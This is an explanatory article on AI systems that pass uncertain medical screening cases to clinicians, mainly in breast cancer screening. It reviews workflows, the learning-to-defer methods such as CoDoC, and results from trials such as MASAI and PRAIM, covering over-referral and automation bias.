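# AI deferral to clinicians in medical screening: clinical outcomes, automation bias and over-referral

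## How screening works and where AI hands cases to clinicians

Screening tests people without symptoms for a disease that few of them have, so that treatment can begin early. Much of the work is reading images, such as mammograms (breast X-rays), retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of that reading. In some arrangements, the AI decides the cases where its output is clear and passes the rest to a clinician, which is called deferral. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides without a clinician. Researchers disagree about whether deferral serves patients better than clinicians alone or AI alone. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening.

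A screening programme is a series of steps, from invitation through testing to diagnosis and treatment, and it works only if every step works, according to WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022). Most organised breast programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) both read the same mammogram. When they disagree or either of them flags something, a further reader or a meeting usually decides the case, in a step called arbitration or consensus. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading as the European standard and as a strain on a profession that is short of staff.

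A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious is recalled, meaning she is invited for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. If doubt remains after those tests, a doctor uses a needle to take a tissue sample, called a biopsy. In eye and skin screening, the equivalent of recall is usually referral to a specialist.

In England, about 96 of every 100 women screened are told that the readers found nothing abnormal, according to PHE Screening's *Breast screening performance report shows we are detecting cancers early* (2018), and just under half of the other four have a needle biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 42 recalls, 10 biopsies and 6 cancers per 1,000 women in Germany. England screened 2.15 million women in 2024–25 and found 19,291 cancers, according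 to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), so a change of one percentage point in the recall rate there would affect about 21,500 women a year.

### The arithmetic of a rare disease

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. At 75% sensitivity, the readers recall 45 of the 60 and send the other 15 home with a normal result. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. At 98.5% specificity, the readers clear 9,791 of the 9,940 women without cancer and recall the other 149. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for the control arm of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, where radiologists reading in pairs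 without AI reached a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%.

Because the disease is rare, more than three in four of the recalled women in the example are healthy, even though the readers judge healthy women correctly 98.5% of the time. The table compares the example with a real population of 99,013 Dutch women, from *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*.

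| Measure | Meaning | Example | Dutch programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women who receive a recall | 194 of 10,000, or 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers that screening finds per 1,000 women | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 45 of 194, or 23% | 19.8% |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that come to light after a negative screen and before the next one is due, per 1,000 women | At most 1.5 | 1.6 |
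| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom screening flags | 75% | 81% |

The interval cancer rate in the example is an upper limit because some of the 15 missed cancers will cause no symptoms before the next screen. Longer follow-up finds more missed cancers and so lowers measured sensitivity, which means that sensitivities from studies with different follow-up are not comparable. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women in two London screening centres for 39 months and also counted cancers from the next screening round as misses. On that count, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of only 48%. Definitions of interval cancer also vary. The *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* includes cancers that surface more than three months after a recall whose tests failed to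 find them.

If specificity falls by one point, to 97.5%, the readers recall about 99 more healthy women without finding any more cancers, and the positive predictive value falls from 23% to 15%. Raising sensitivity by one point finds 0.6 more cancers. A missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, but much of the argument over AI in screening is about how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer.

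An AI screening system gives each image a score and calls a case positive if the score is above a threshold, known as its operating point. Anyone who runs the system has to choose this threshold, knowingly or not, and it determines the rate of positive calls. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Human readers also have thresholds, and these can move. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* compares Dutch screening in 1997–2006 and 2007–2016. Between the two periods, the recall rate rose from 1.2% to 2.8%, the detection rate rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 1,000, and the positive predictive value fell from 41.2% to 23.2%. If nothing else had changed between the periods, this would mean roughly ten extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

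### Where the AI enters the work

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. On average, AI barely changed the recall rate, but its effect varied widely between workflows. Recalls fell by 11% under triage. Where AI replaced one of the two readers, results ranged from a modest fall in recalls to a 90% rise. The workflows differ in who sees the AI's output, when they see it, and who makes the final decision.

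In triage, the AI's score determines how many clinicians, if any, read an image. MASAI used a mild form, in which the software scored every examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. From score 8 upwards, the radiologists also saw marks on suspicious areas. They made every recall decision themselves, although under the protocol they were expected to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Gatekeeper triage goes further by having the AI clear low-scoring examinations without a clinician seeing them.

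In decision referral, the AI clears cases it is confident are normal, recalls those it is confident are positive, and defers the cases in between to clinicians, who make the final decision. In a Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, scores below 5 counted as normal, scores above about 9.99 led straight to recall, and two radiologists read the rest. The AI cleared 63% of the examinations. In a German simulation, a single radiologist read the cases in between. Both simulations reused decisions that radiologists had made without seeing any AI output.

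In a safety-net design, the clinician reads first and the AI flags possible misses afterwards. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists using the AI-supported viewer read each examination without AI marks on the images. If a radiologist judged an image normal but the AI had scored it as highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and outlined the suspicious region. Radiologists could accept or reject the alert, and they made the final decision on every examination. The alert appeared for 2,233 of 260,739 women, and radiologists changed their verdict for 1,077 of them. The viewer also tagged low-scoring examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see that tag in their worklist before opening the images.

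*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, where the AI's output was introduced even later. Two readers and any arbiters finished their work without seeing it. Clinicians received the AI's results only when it had flagged a case for recall and the human readers had not. They then reviewed the case again and decided whether to recall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar design, in which a high AI score sends an examination to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist has flagged it.

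When AI serves as an independent second reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists, and the other still reads every image unaided. If they agree, the case is closed. Otherwise it goes to arbiters, who make the final decision, usually with the AI's marks in front of them. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tests a cautious variant in which the AI's result counts only when it matches the first reader's, and a second human reads every case where they differ. A cruder variant drops arbitration and recalls any woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flags. In one German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, this rule raised recalls among 17,884 women from 2,390 to as many as 4,551.

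In the simplest workflow, every reader sees the AI's marks and scores from the start. Every reader still makes a decision, and the programme saves no readings. This workflow also creates the most opportunity for automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The European Society of Breast Imaging regards AI output as an optional aid, and its recommendations advise that radiologists may overrule it without explaining why in their report (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*).

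### Whether anyone reads the confident cases

Under strict deferral, no clinician reads the cases on which the AI is confident. Under AI assistance, clinicians read every case, and the AI affects only how many clinicians read each one, the order of reading or the time spent. Gatekeeper triage and the full form of decision referral are strict deferral. MASAI, PRAIM and GEMINI used AI assistance. Using AI as a second reader is also assistance, because one human still reads every image.

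The terms used in the literature don't always separate assistance from strict deferral. Eisemann and colleagues describe PRAIM as a decision-referral approach, but its radiologists also read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a normal tag nor an alert. PRAIM's results are therefore about assistance, and they don't prove that AI can safely clear mammograms alone.

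The PRAIM data allow an estimate of what would have changed under strict deferral, with nobody reading the images that the AI tagged as normal. In the AI group, 154,891 examinations carried this tag. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of those women, 20 of whom had cancer. Under strict deferral, the 1,885 women without cancer would have avoided a recall, but the 20 with cancer would have received a normal result. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this case and estimated that detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, slightly less than the 17.6% increase they measured, and that recall would have been 15.0% lower, compared with the measured 2.5% reduction. They assumed that radiologists would have read the remaining images just as they did in the study.

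The AITIC trial also used strict deferral in live screening. Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations and the AI alone cleared the rest.

### Too many cases for clinicians, or too many patients for tests

Over-deferral wastes clinicians' time by passing them cases that the AI would have decided at least as well. Over-referral means sending more people without the disease for follow-up than the extra disease found can justify. Much of the harm from over-referral falls on patients, through worry, visits and biopsies.

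A workflow can produce many deferrals but few referrals. In GEMINI, the AI sent 1,345 additional examinations to clinicians, who recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. The extra reviews also added less work than one might expect from their number, since 848 of them took half a minute or less.

At one of the two London centres in the study by Warren and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158, an increase of 142%. The recall rate still fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, because the arbiters rejected most of the AI's false alarms, though they also rejected some cases it had flagged correctly.

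The number of cases an AI defers to clinicians does not show how many healthy people will be called back for tests. In the AITIC trial, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% because fewer cases reached them, yet the recall rate rose by 14.8%, according to the trial's abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer reproduces. Detection also rose by 15.2%, so whether the extra recalls count as over-referral depends on how valuable it was to find the extra cancers.

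### Which results say most about patients

Accuracy on stored images is the least informative evidence. Researchers can quickly run an AI on hundreds of thousands of archived mammograms, but if only the AI flags a woman, nobody recalled her at the time, so researchers often can't tell whether she had cancer. Only seven of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed checked negative screens against a cancer registry. Software can also behave differently once installed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports strong results for Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms, but in a later live run at 12 sites, the incoming data differed enough to require a new threshold. Computer-aided detection, the previous generation of software for marking suspicious areas, did well in experiments, but *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted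 screen reading to improve early detection* reports that in practice it led to more recalls and biopsies without finding more cancer.

Detection and recall rates in live use are better evidence, because real clinicians act on the output and biopsies settle the diagnosis. But a higher detection rate isn't always better, because it can include overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have harmed the person. An English patient leaflet reprinted by WHO estimates that screening saves about one life for every 200 women screened, while about three in every 200 are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. In PRAIM, screening detected about one more cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group. About 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become invasive.

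The number of interval cancers is a more meaningful measure. These are cancers that screening failed to catch in time, and they tend to be aggressive. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls their frequency a central measure of a screening test. If a new method finds more cancers at screening but interval cancers do not fall, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. However, interval cancers are rare and slow to appear. MASAI followed about 106,000 women for two years and recorded 175 interval cancers.

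Breast screening exists to prevent deaths. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* cites cohort studies in which taking part in organised mammography screening was associated with a 20–30% lower death rate from breast cancer. No one knows whether AI reading makes this difference larger or smaller. A trial would have to detect a change in an already small number of deaths over many years, while the software kept changing.

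### Four views of deferral

Supporters of deferral argue that AI and clinicians make mistakes on different cases, so sending each case to whichever is more likely to be right works better than relying on either alone. Others think the best systems already read cases well enough to decide by themselves, and that adding a final review by a clinician increases cost and error. Sceptics of human oversight argue that clinicians tend to follow the AI when it is wrong, which would leave patients without an effective check. Another objection is that deferral sends too many healthy people, who make up most of those screened, for tests they do not need.

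## The case for deferral: sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Researchers use the term complementarity for the tendency of AI and clinicians to make mistakes on different cases. Deferral can exploit it even if one of them is better than the other overall. The error rate of the whole arrangement depends on how often each is wrong on the cases they actually decide:

*System error = coverage × AI error on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × clinician error on deferred cases*

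Suppose the AI keeps 60% of the cases and gets 1% of them wrong, while clinicians get 8% of the deferred cases wrong. The system's error rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8%, or 3.8%. Comparing this with AI alone or clinicians alone also requires each one's error rate on the cases the other handled. The table uses assumed error rates of 10% for the AI on the deferred cases and 2% for clinicians on the kept cases.

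| Who decides | Error on the 60% kept | Error on the 40% deferred | Error on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Clinicians alone | 2% | 8% | 4.4% |
| AI with deferral | 1% (AI) | 8% (clinicians) | 3.8% |

All of the gain comes from choosing which cases to defer. If the same AI deferred 40% of the cases at random, the error rate would be about 4.5%, between the rates for AI alone and clinicians alone.

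Deferral leads to fewer mistakes than clinicians alone only if the AI is right more often than they are on the cases it keeps, and to fewer than the AI alone only if clinicians are right more often on the cases it defers. A low-confidence AI score does not guarantee that clinicians will do better, because an image that is hard for the AI to classify may be hard for them too. In the example, clinicians are wrong four times as often on the deferred cases as on the others. If they were wrong on 12% of the deferred cases, the AI's own answers would be more likely to be right, and sending those cases to clinicians would be over-deferral.

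The formula counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equal errors, which is too crude for screening. Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, software that cleared everybody would miss every cancer but have an error rate of only 0.6%. Screening studies therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, or weight the two kinds of error differently.

### Learning which cases to defer

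Classifiers that abstain when they are unsure are an old idea in machine learning, but the rule for abstaining usually doesn't depend on how well the person who receives the case will do. Learning to defer, which dates from about 2018, adds that information. Researchers train a router, software that chooses between the AI and a human for each case, on the past performance of both.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treat deferral as a budgeting problem in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. A planner with a fixed number of human readings chooses which images go to the AI and how many doctors read each of the others, to minimize total error. They tried this on retinal photographs, which doctors grade for damage from diabetes. For each photograph, they estimated how much more error a doctor would make than the AI, then gave the AI those with the largest difference.

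Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the AI on about 4%. The best split of the photographs between them reduced the error to about 3.5%. The AI's error rate varied widely across the photographs. It made no mistakes on roughly 40% of them and far more than usual on a small group. Raghu and colleagues point out that even someone who regarded an AI error as much worse than a human one would have reason to automate that 40%.

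Part of their gain came from having several doctors grade each photograph the AI left to them. This took the same total number of readings, because the AI had already handled the easy photographs. A screening programme that used deferral to cut its radiologists' workload would not get this part of the gain, because the saved readings would not be reassigned to the remaining cases.

A router can also reach good accuracy while wasting clinicians' time. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two ways of training a router to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96. The F1 score combines the share of sick patients found with the share of positive calls that are correct. The router that accounted for the AI's uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, whereas the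 one that ignored it deferred 69%. Nearly half of the second router's deferrals therefore did not improve the F1 score. Researchers can discourage unnecessary deferrals by adding a penalty for each human reading, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.

### How CoDoC chooses

Many methods train the router and the diagnostic AI together. Hospitals can rarely do this, because regulation often requires medical software to stay fixed and manufacturers keep its workings private. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google and DeepMind, designed a router that works without changing the diagnostic AI. They introduced it as CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022).

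CoDoC uses the diagnostic AI's score and does not process the image itself. To set it up, researchers collect past cases that were not used to train the diagnostic AI. For each case they record the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinicians' verdict, and whether the patient had the disease, which a biopsy or laboratory test usually confirms or rules out. These records show how reliable the clinicians were at each level of the AI's score.

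The next step is to work out what deferral would gain or lose at each score. In the earlier population of 10,000 women with 60 cancers, suppose that 1,000 women, ten of them with cancer, have scores in a narrow band just below the AI's operating point. The AI would clear all 1,000 and miss the ten cancers. If clinicians caught six of the ten but also flagged 30 healthy women, deferring this band would find six more cancers and add 30 false alarms. The AI would flag every woman with a score just above the operating point, so deferring those cases would spare the healthy women whom clinicians clear but lose the cancers that clinicians miss.

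Dvijotham and colleagues express this trade as an advantage function. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight on sensitivity, let *z* be the AI's score, and let P stand for the share of diseased or healthy cases that fit the description. The function then takes this form:

- Below the operating point: advantage(*z*) = *w* × P(score *z* and clinician flags, among the diseased) − (1 − *w*) × P(score *z* and clinician flags, among the healthy)
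- Above the operating point: advantage(*z*) = (1 − *w*) × P(score *z* and clinician clears, among the healthy) − *w* × P(score *z* and clinician clears, among the diseased)

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. The choice of *w* matters a lot. With equal weights, finding 0.6 more cancers in this population would offset about 99 false alarms.

Because cancers are rare, the raw counts at any one score are small and erratic. Many pairs of thresholds would fit the past cases equally well, with no way to tell which would work on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the counts into continuous curves before calculating the advantage, and they choose the amount of smoothing by checking it on cases they set aside. The scores where the smoothed advantage crosses zero become the edges of the deferral region. Smoothing made almost no difference where past cases were plentiful,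 but it did better than a plain search for thresholds on a New York dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

CoDoC usually accepts the AI's classification when the AI's score is very low or very high, and defers cases with scores in between to clinicians. It is a form of strict deferral, in which deferred cases go through the ordinary clinical workflow and clinicians don't see the AI's output.

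### Results on stored mammograms

The largest test used the records of 25,856 women who attended two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months, so the comparison also covers cancers that the original readers missed. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), published when the final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*, reports 25% fewer false positives than the usual UK workflow, with no loss of true positives and two thirds fewer cases for clinicians to read. The abstract of the 2022 preprint also gives 25%, but its specificities of 96.9% with CoDoC and 96.1% without imply a reduction of about 20%.

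The table gives results from the preprint at settings that favour specificity. Each cell shows sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent.

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | AI with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, community centre | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, New York hospital | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
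| Tuberculosis, product 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, product 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The UK result in the table is the most persuasive for breast screening. The AI alone was worse than double reading on both measures, but the combination was slightly better on both. The combination would have spared about 200 of these women a needless recall and cut readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

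Other UK settings look less impressive. One raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. In this group of women, it found about 14 more cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms, or roughly 18 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues still classed the specificity as non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse than the old method's by more than their chosen margin of five percentage points. That margin corresponds to almost 1,300 healthy women in this group.

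They also tried deferring to a single reader, which required only 0.15 human readings per case, and described this as more accurate than double reading. It raised fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, or about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. Whether a programme should accept more missed cancers to save that much reading time is a decision about values, and a wide statistical margin can hide that decision.

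In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The AI had not been trained on the community centre's population, and its accuracy fell there. Deferral still beat both the AI and the radiologists while cutting human readings by 55%. At the New York hospital, where the AI came from a different developer, deferral would have reduced recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000 examinations. The sensitivities there are based on about 30 cancers, so the gap between 96.7% and 86.7% is only three women. That dataset also counted only cancers that a biopsy confirmed within 120 days, and many cancers that radiologists missed would have been found after that.

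CoDoC partly compensated for the AI's poor performance on some groups of women. In the UK data, the AI's specificity for women over 70 was much worse than a reader's. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more of these women's cases because more of their scores fell in the deferral region. This recovered much of the lost accuracy but still did not surpass the reader's. A router that uses only the score must treat a 72-year-old and a 52-year-old with the same score alike, even if the AI is far less reliable for one of them.

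### Tuberculosis products that left nothing to defer

Tuberculosis screening programmes often use a chest X-ray to decide who needs Xpert, a laboratory test for the bacterium's genetic material in sputum. A more specific X-ray reading saves money because fewer people without tuberculosis are sent for the test. Dvijotham and colleagues used the records of 23,954 people who attended three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Everyone had an Xpert test, whatever their X-ray showed, so the comparison is cleaner than in breast screening, where women who are not recalled do not have a biopsy.

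Three radiologists and five commercial AI products had read the X-rays independently. For three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. This required a radiologist to read the X-ray of one in every three or four people. With CoDoC, these three products would have avoided 6% more Xpert tests on average.

For the other two products, deferral was no better than the AI alone. The table shows that deferral raised product 5's specificity but lowered its sensitivity, which changing the AI's operating point could also have done. To find out whether a better router would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues ran a test that deliberately favoured deferral. They allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and tuned them on the same cases used to measure performance. Even then, the best possible result was barely better than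 the AI alone.

These two products were also the most accurate of the five, and much better than the radiologists. There was hardly any range of scores at which radiologists made fewer mistakes than the AI, so any substantial deferral would have been over-deferral. This finding applies only to routers that use the AI's score. A router that also examined the image might find cases that radiologists read better, and radiologists may notice other lung diseases that tuberculosis software does not look for. Still, complementarity needs to be measured for each product and each group of clinicians before a router is installed. A screening centre could run the same test on its own records to find out whether deferral would help.

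Whether an AI or a clinician is likelier to be right can also depend on the stage of a disease. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that divided CT scans of the liver between an AI and radiologists. The radiologists were better at recognising advanced scarring, and the AI was better at early scarring. Deferral cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

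### A weaker AI that still improved on the radiologist

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, had already found support for deferral using German mammograms. They set the lower and upper thresholds of a decision-referral system on one group of women and tested it at two screening sites that had supplied no training images. The test included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, and they weighted the results to match the actual mix of examinations in German screening.

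When the AI decided every case, it did worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. With decision referral, the same AI decided only the examinations where its score was extreme, and the radiologist decided the rest. Sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.3%, both higher than the radiologist achieved alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the examinations. The combination did better because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the examinations with extreme scores.

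The outcomes depended on the thresholds chosen. One pair let the AI clear 73.8% of examinations and raised specificity by 2.5 points, with sensitivity about the same as the radiologist's. Another cleared 44.5% and raised sensitivity by 6.1 points, but lowered specificity by 2.4 points. Which pair is better depends on the programme's priorities. A programme short of radiologists might prefer the first, while one worried about missed cancers might prefer the second.

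The study compared decision referral with a single radiologist before the consensus meeting, but German screening uses two. The data also included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by construction and no alternative could have exceeded it. The study therefore shows that decision referral can improve one reader's work. CoDoC's UK test is stronger evidence on whether deferral can beat a double-reading programme, because it used the programme's final decisions and followed the women for more than three years.

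Both studies predate research that tried AI in live screening. Stefan Bunk and Christian Leibig, who worked on the German simulation, later worked with Eisemann and colleagues on PRAIM.

### A router that knew only the disease

A system can also show clinicians the AI's output on the cases it defers. This might help with some cases and mislead with others, so Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, let their router accept the AI's answer, defer to an unaided radiologist, or defer to a radiologist who also saw the AI's output.

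Sun and colleagues used Collab-CXR, a public dataset of 324 chest X-rays. Radiologists had estimated the probability of about a hundred abnormalities on these images, both with and without help from an AI. The AI covered 14 of the abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, so the study used those. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the radiologists into one imaginary expert. This gave them enough data to train on, but it removed the differences between individual readers.

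The pooled radiologist answered 91.9% of the questions correctly when unaided and 92.3% with the AI's help. The AI alone answered 92.0% correctly. A conventional router with two options also reached 92.0%, so ordinary deferral did not improve on the AI alone. With three options, the router reached 97.5% and sent 38.2% of the cases to a radiologist. If that accuracy held in practice, it would remove about two thirds of the errors.

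The router may have done this without assessing individual images. When Sun and colleagues varied the information it received, a version that knew only which disease was in question, and had neither the image nor the AI's score, also reached 97.5%. That version could not tell a clear image from a doubtful one. It could only learn a fixed rule, for instance that the AI should judge heart size and a radiologist should look for fractures.

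A rule of that kind could be useful and would be easy to explain and check. But supporters of deferral usually want to find the individual patients on whom the AI is likely to be wrong, which such a rule doesn't do. The rule might not save many readings either, because a radiologist would have to open every image to answer the same questions for every patient.

The size of the improvement is also hard to explain. With a fixed rule for each disease, overall accuracy is the selected reader's accuracy averaged across diseases. Choosing between the AI and the unaided radiologist gained nothing, so nearly all of the 5.5 points would have to come from diseases on which the AI-guided radiologist was far better than both. But when Sun and colleagues built simulated readers to match Collab-CXR, they set the guided reader's accuracy between the other two for most diseases. They suggest that the two-option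 router overfitted, learning quirks of a small dataset. The result should be repeated on more images before anyone relies on it.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger collections, where the three-option router reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for ordinary deferral. Those collections contain real radiologists' readings, but none made with AI help. The team generated both the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings by randomly changing some of the correct answers, at a rate that depended on the disease. A router that is given the disease therefore already has most of the useful information in the data.

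Sun and colleagues extend learning to defer by adding the choice of whether to show the clinician the AI's output. They describe their work as the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical data with human readings, but Raghu and colleagues had used real doctors' grades in 2019, and CoDoC was tested on clinicians' actual screening decisions, also with a fixed diagnostic AI.

### Clinicians who never received a deferred case

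No clinician in these studies received a case because an AI had deferred it. When CoDoC defers a mammogram from 2013, the result is the decision readers made that year, when the image was one of many in an ordinary session. Leibig and colleagues likewise used past decisions for cases where the AI was not confident, and assumed that radiologists would accept every confident verdict from the AI, right or wrong. The radiologists in Collab-CXR responded to AI output, but no deferral system had selected their cases as ones the AI should not decide.

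The theory has the same gap. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, note that many mathematical models of deferral treat a person's answer as independent of how the AI's advice is presented. Deferral also changes the mix of cases the clinician sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three routers on chest X-rays in which a collapsed lung was rare. When the routers deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images showing a collapsed lung. The condition was therefore about four or five times as common among the deferred images as in the whole set, and a radiologist who noticed this might start to read differently.

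Clinicians might become more accurate because they have fewer images to read and can give each one more attention, or less accurate because a run of difficult images tires them. In the example at the start of this section, if their error rate on deferred cases fell from 8% to 7%, the system's error rate would fall from 3.8% to 3.4%. If their error rate instead rose to 9.5%, the system's would rise to 4.4%, the same as for clinicians working without AI.

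## What happened when AI shared the reading in live breast screening

In live screening, radiologists receive cases that an AI has already sorted. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. PRAIM compared German examinations that radiologists read with and without AI, and the Capital Region of Denmark compared its programme before and after it introduced AI. All three found more cancers with AI, but they differ in how well they rule out other explanations for the increase.

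### How MASAI assigned one reader or two

MASAI enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The image archive allocated each examination at random after the radiographer took the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew her group. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

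In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored the examinations first. Two radiologists read those with the top score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. When the software failed to produce a score, which happened in 0.7% of cases, two radiologists read the examination, as in the control group.

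Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the viewer initially hid the marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists were instructed to read the images unaided and turn the marks on at the end. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that they restricted the marks to scores of 8 and above because too many could distract readers and increase false alarms.

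Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare in a worklist may recall fewer healthy women from it, and one who knows that cancer is common may miss fewer cases. The same bias could do harm when the score is wrong, because a cancer with a score of 2 would go to a single reader who expects to find nothing.

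Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, screening found cancer in one of every 14 with a risk score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The 490 examinations that the software rated as extra high risk, 1.2% of the total, accounted for 136 of the 244 cancers found.

### More cancers and almost no extra false alarms

A single reader might miss cancers that a pair would catch, so the researchers checked the detection rate once the trial had reached 80,000 women. They could have halted the trial if the rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group.

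*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported screening results for the whole trial. The table combines these results with the two-year follow-up by Gommers and colleagues.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
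| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so only seven more healthy women were recalled. This is about one extra recall for each extra cancer, whereas the Dutch programme had about ten when its readers lowered their own threshold for recall. The data are compatible with anything from 9% fewer to 11% more false alarms in the AI group.

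Radiologists kept false alarms down by overruling the software. The protocol favoured recall for the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group, but Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised the recall rate from 2.1% to about 2.8%.

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, but they estimated that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women. Reading time may have fallen by less than 44%, because the readings avoided were mostly second readings of low-scoring images, which are probably quicker than average.

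Because MASAI changed the number of readers and also gave them the AI's score and marks, it can't show which change raised detection. Earlier live studies in Sweden and Hungary found only 4–5% more cancers with AI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that their larger gain of 29% may come from different software or from letting radiologists see the AI's output while they read.

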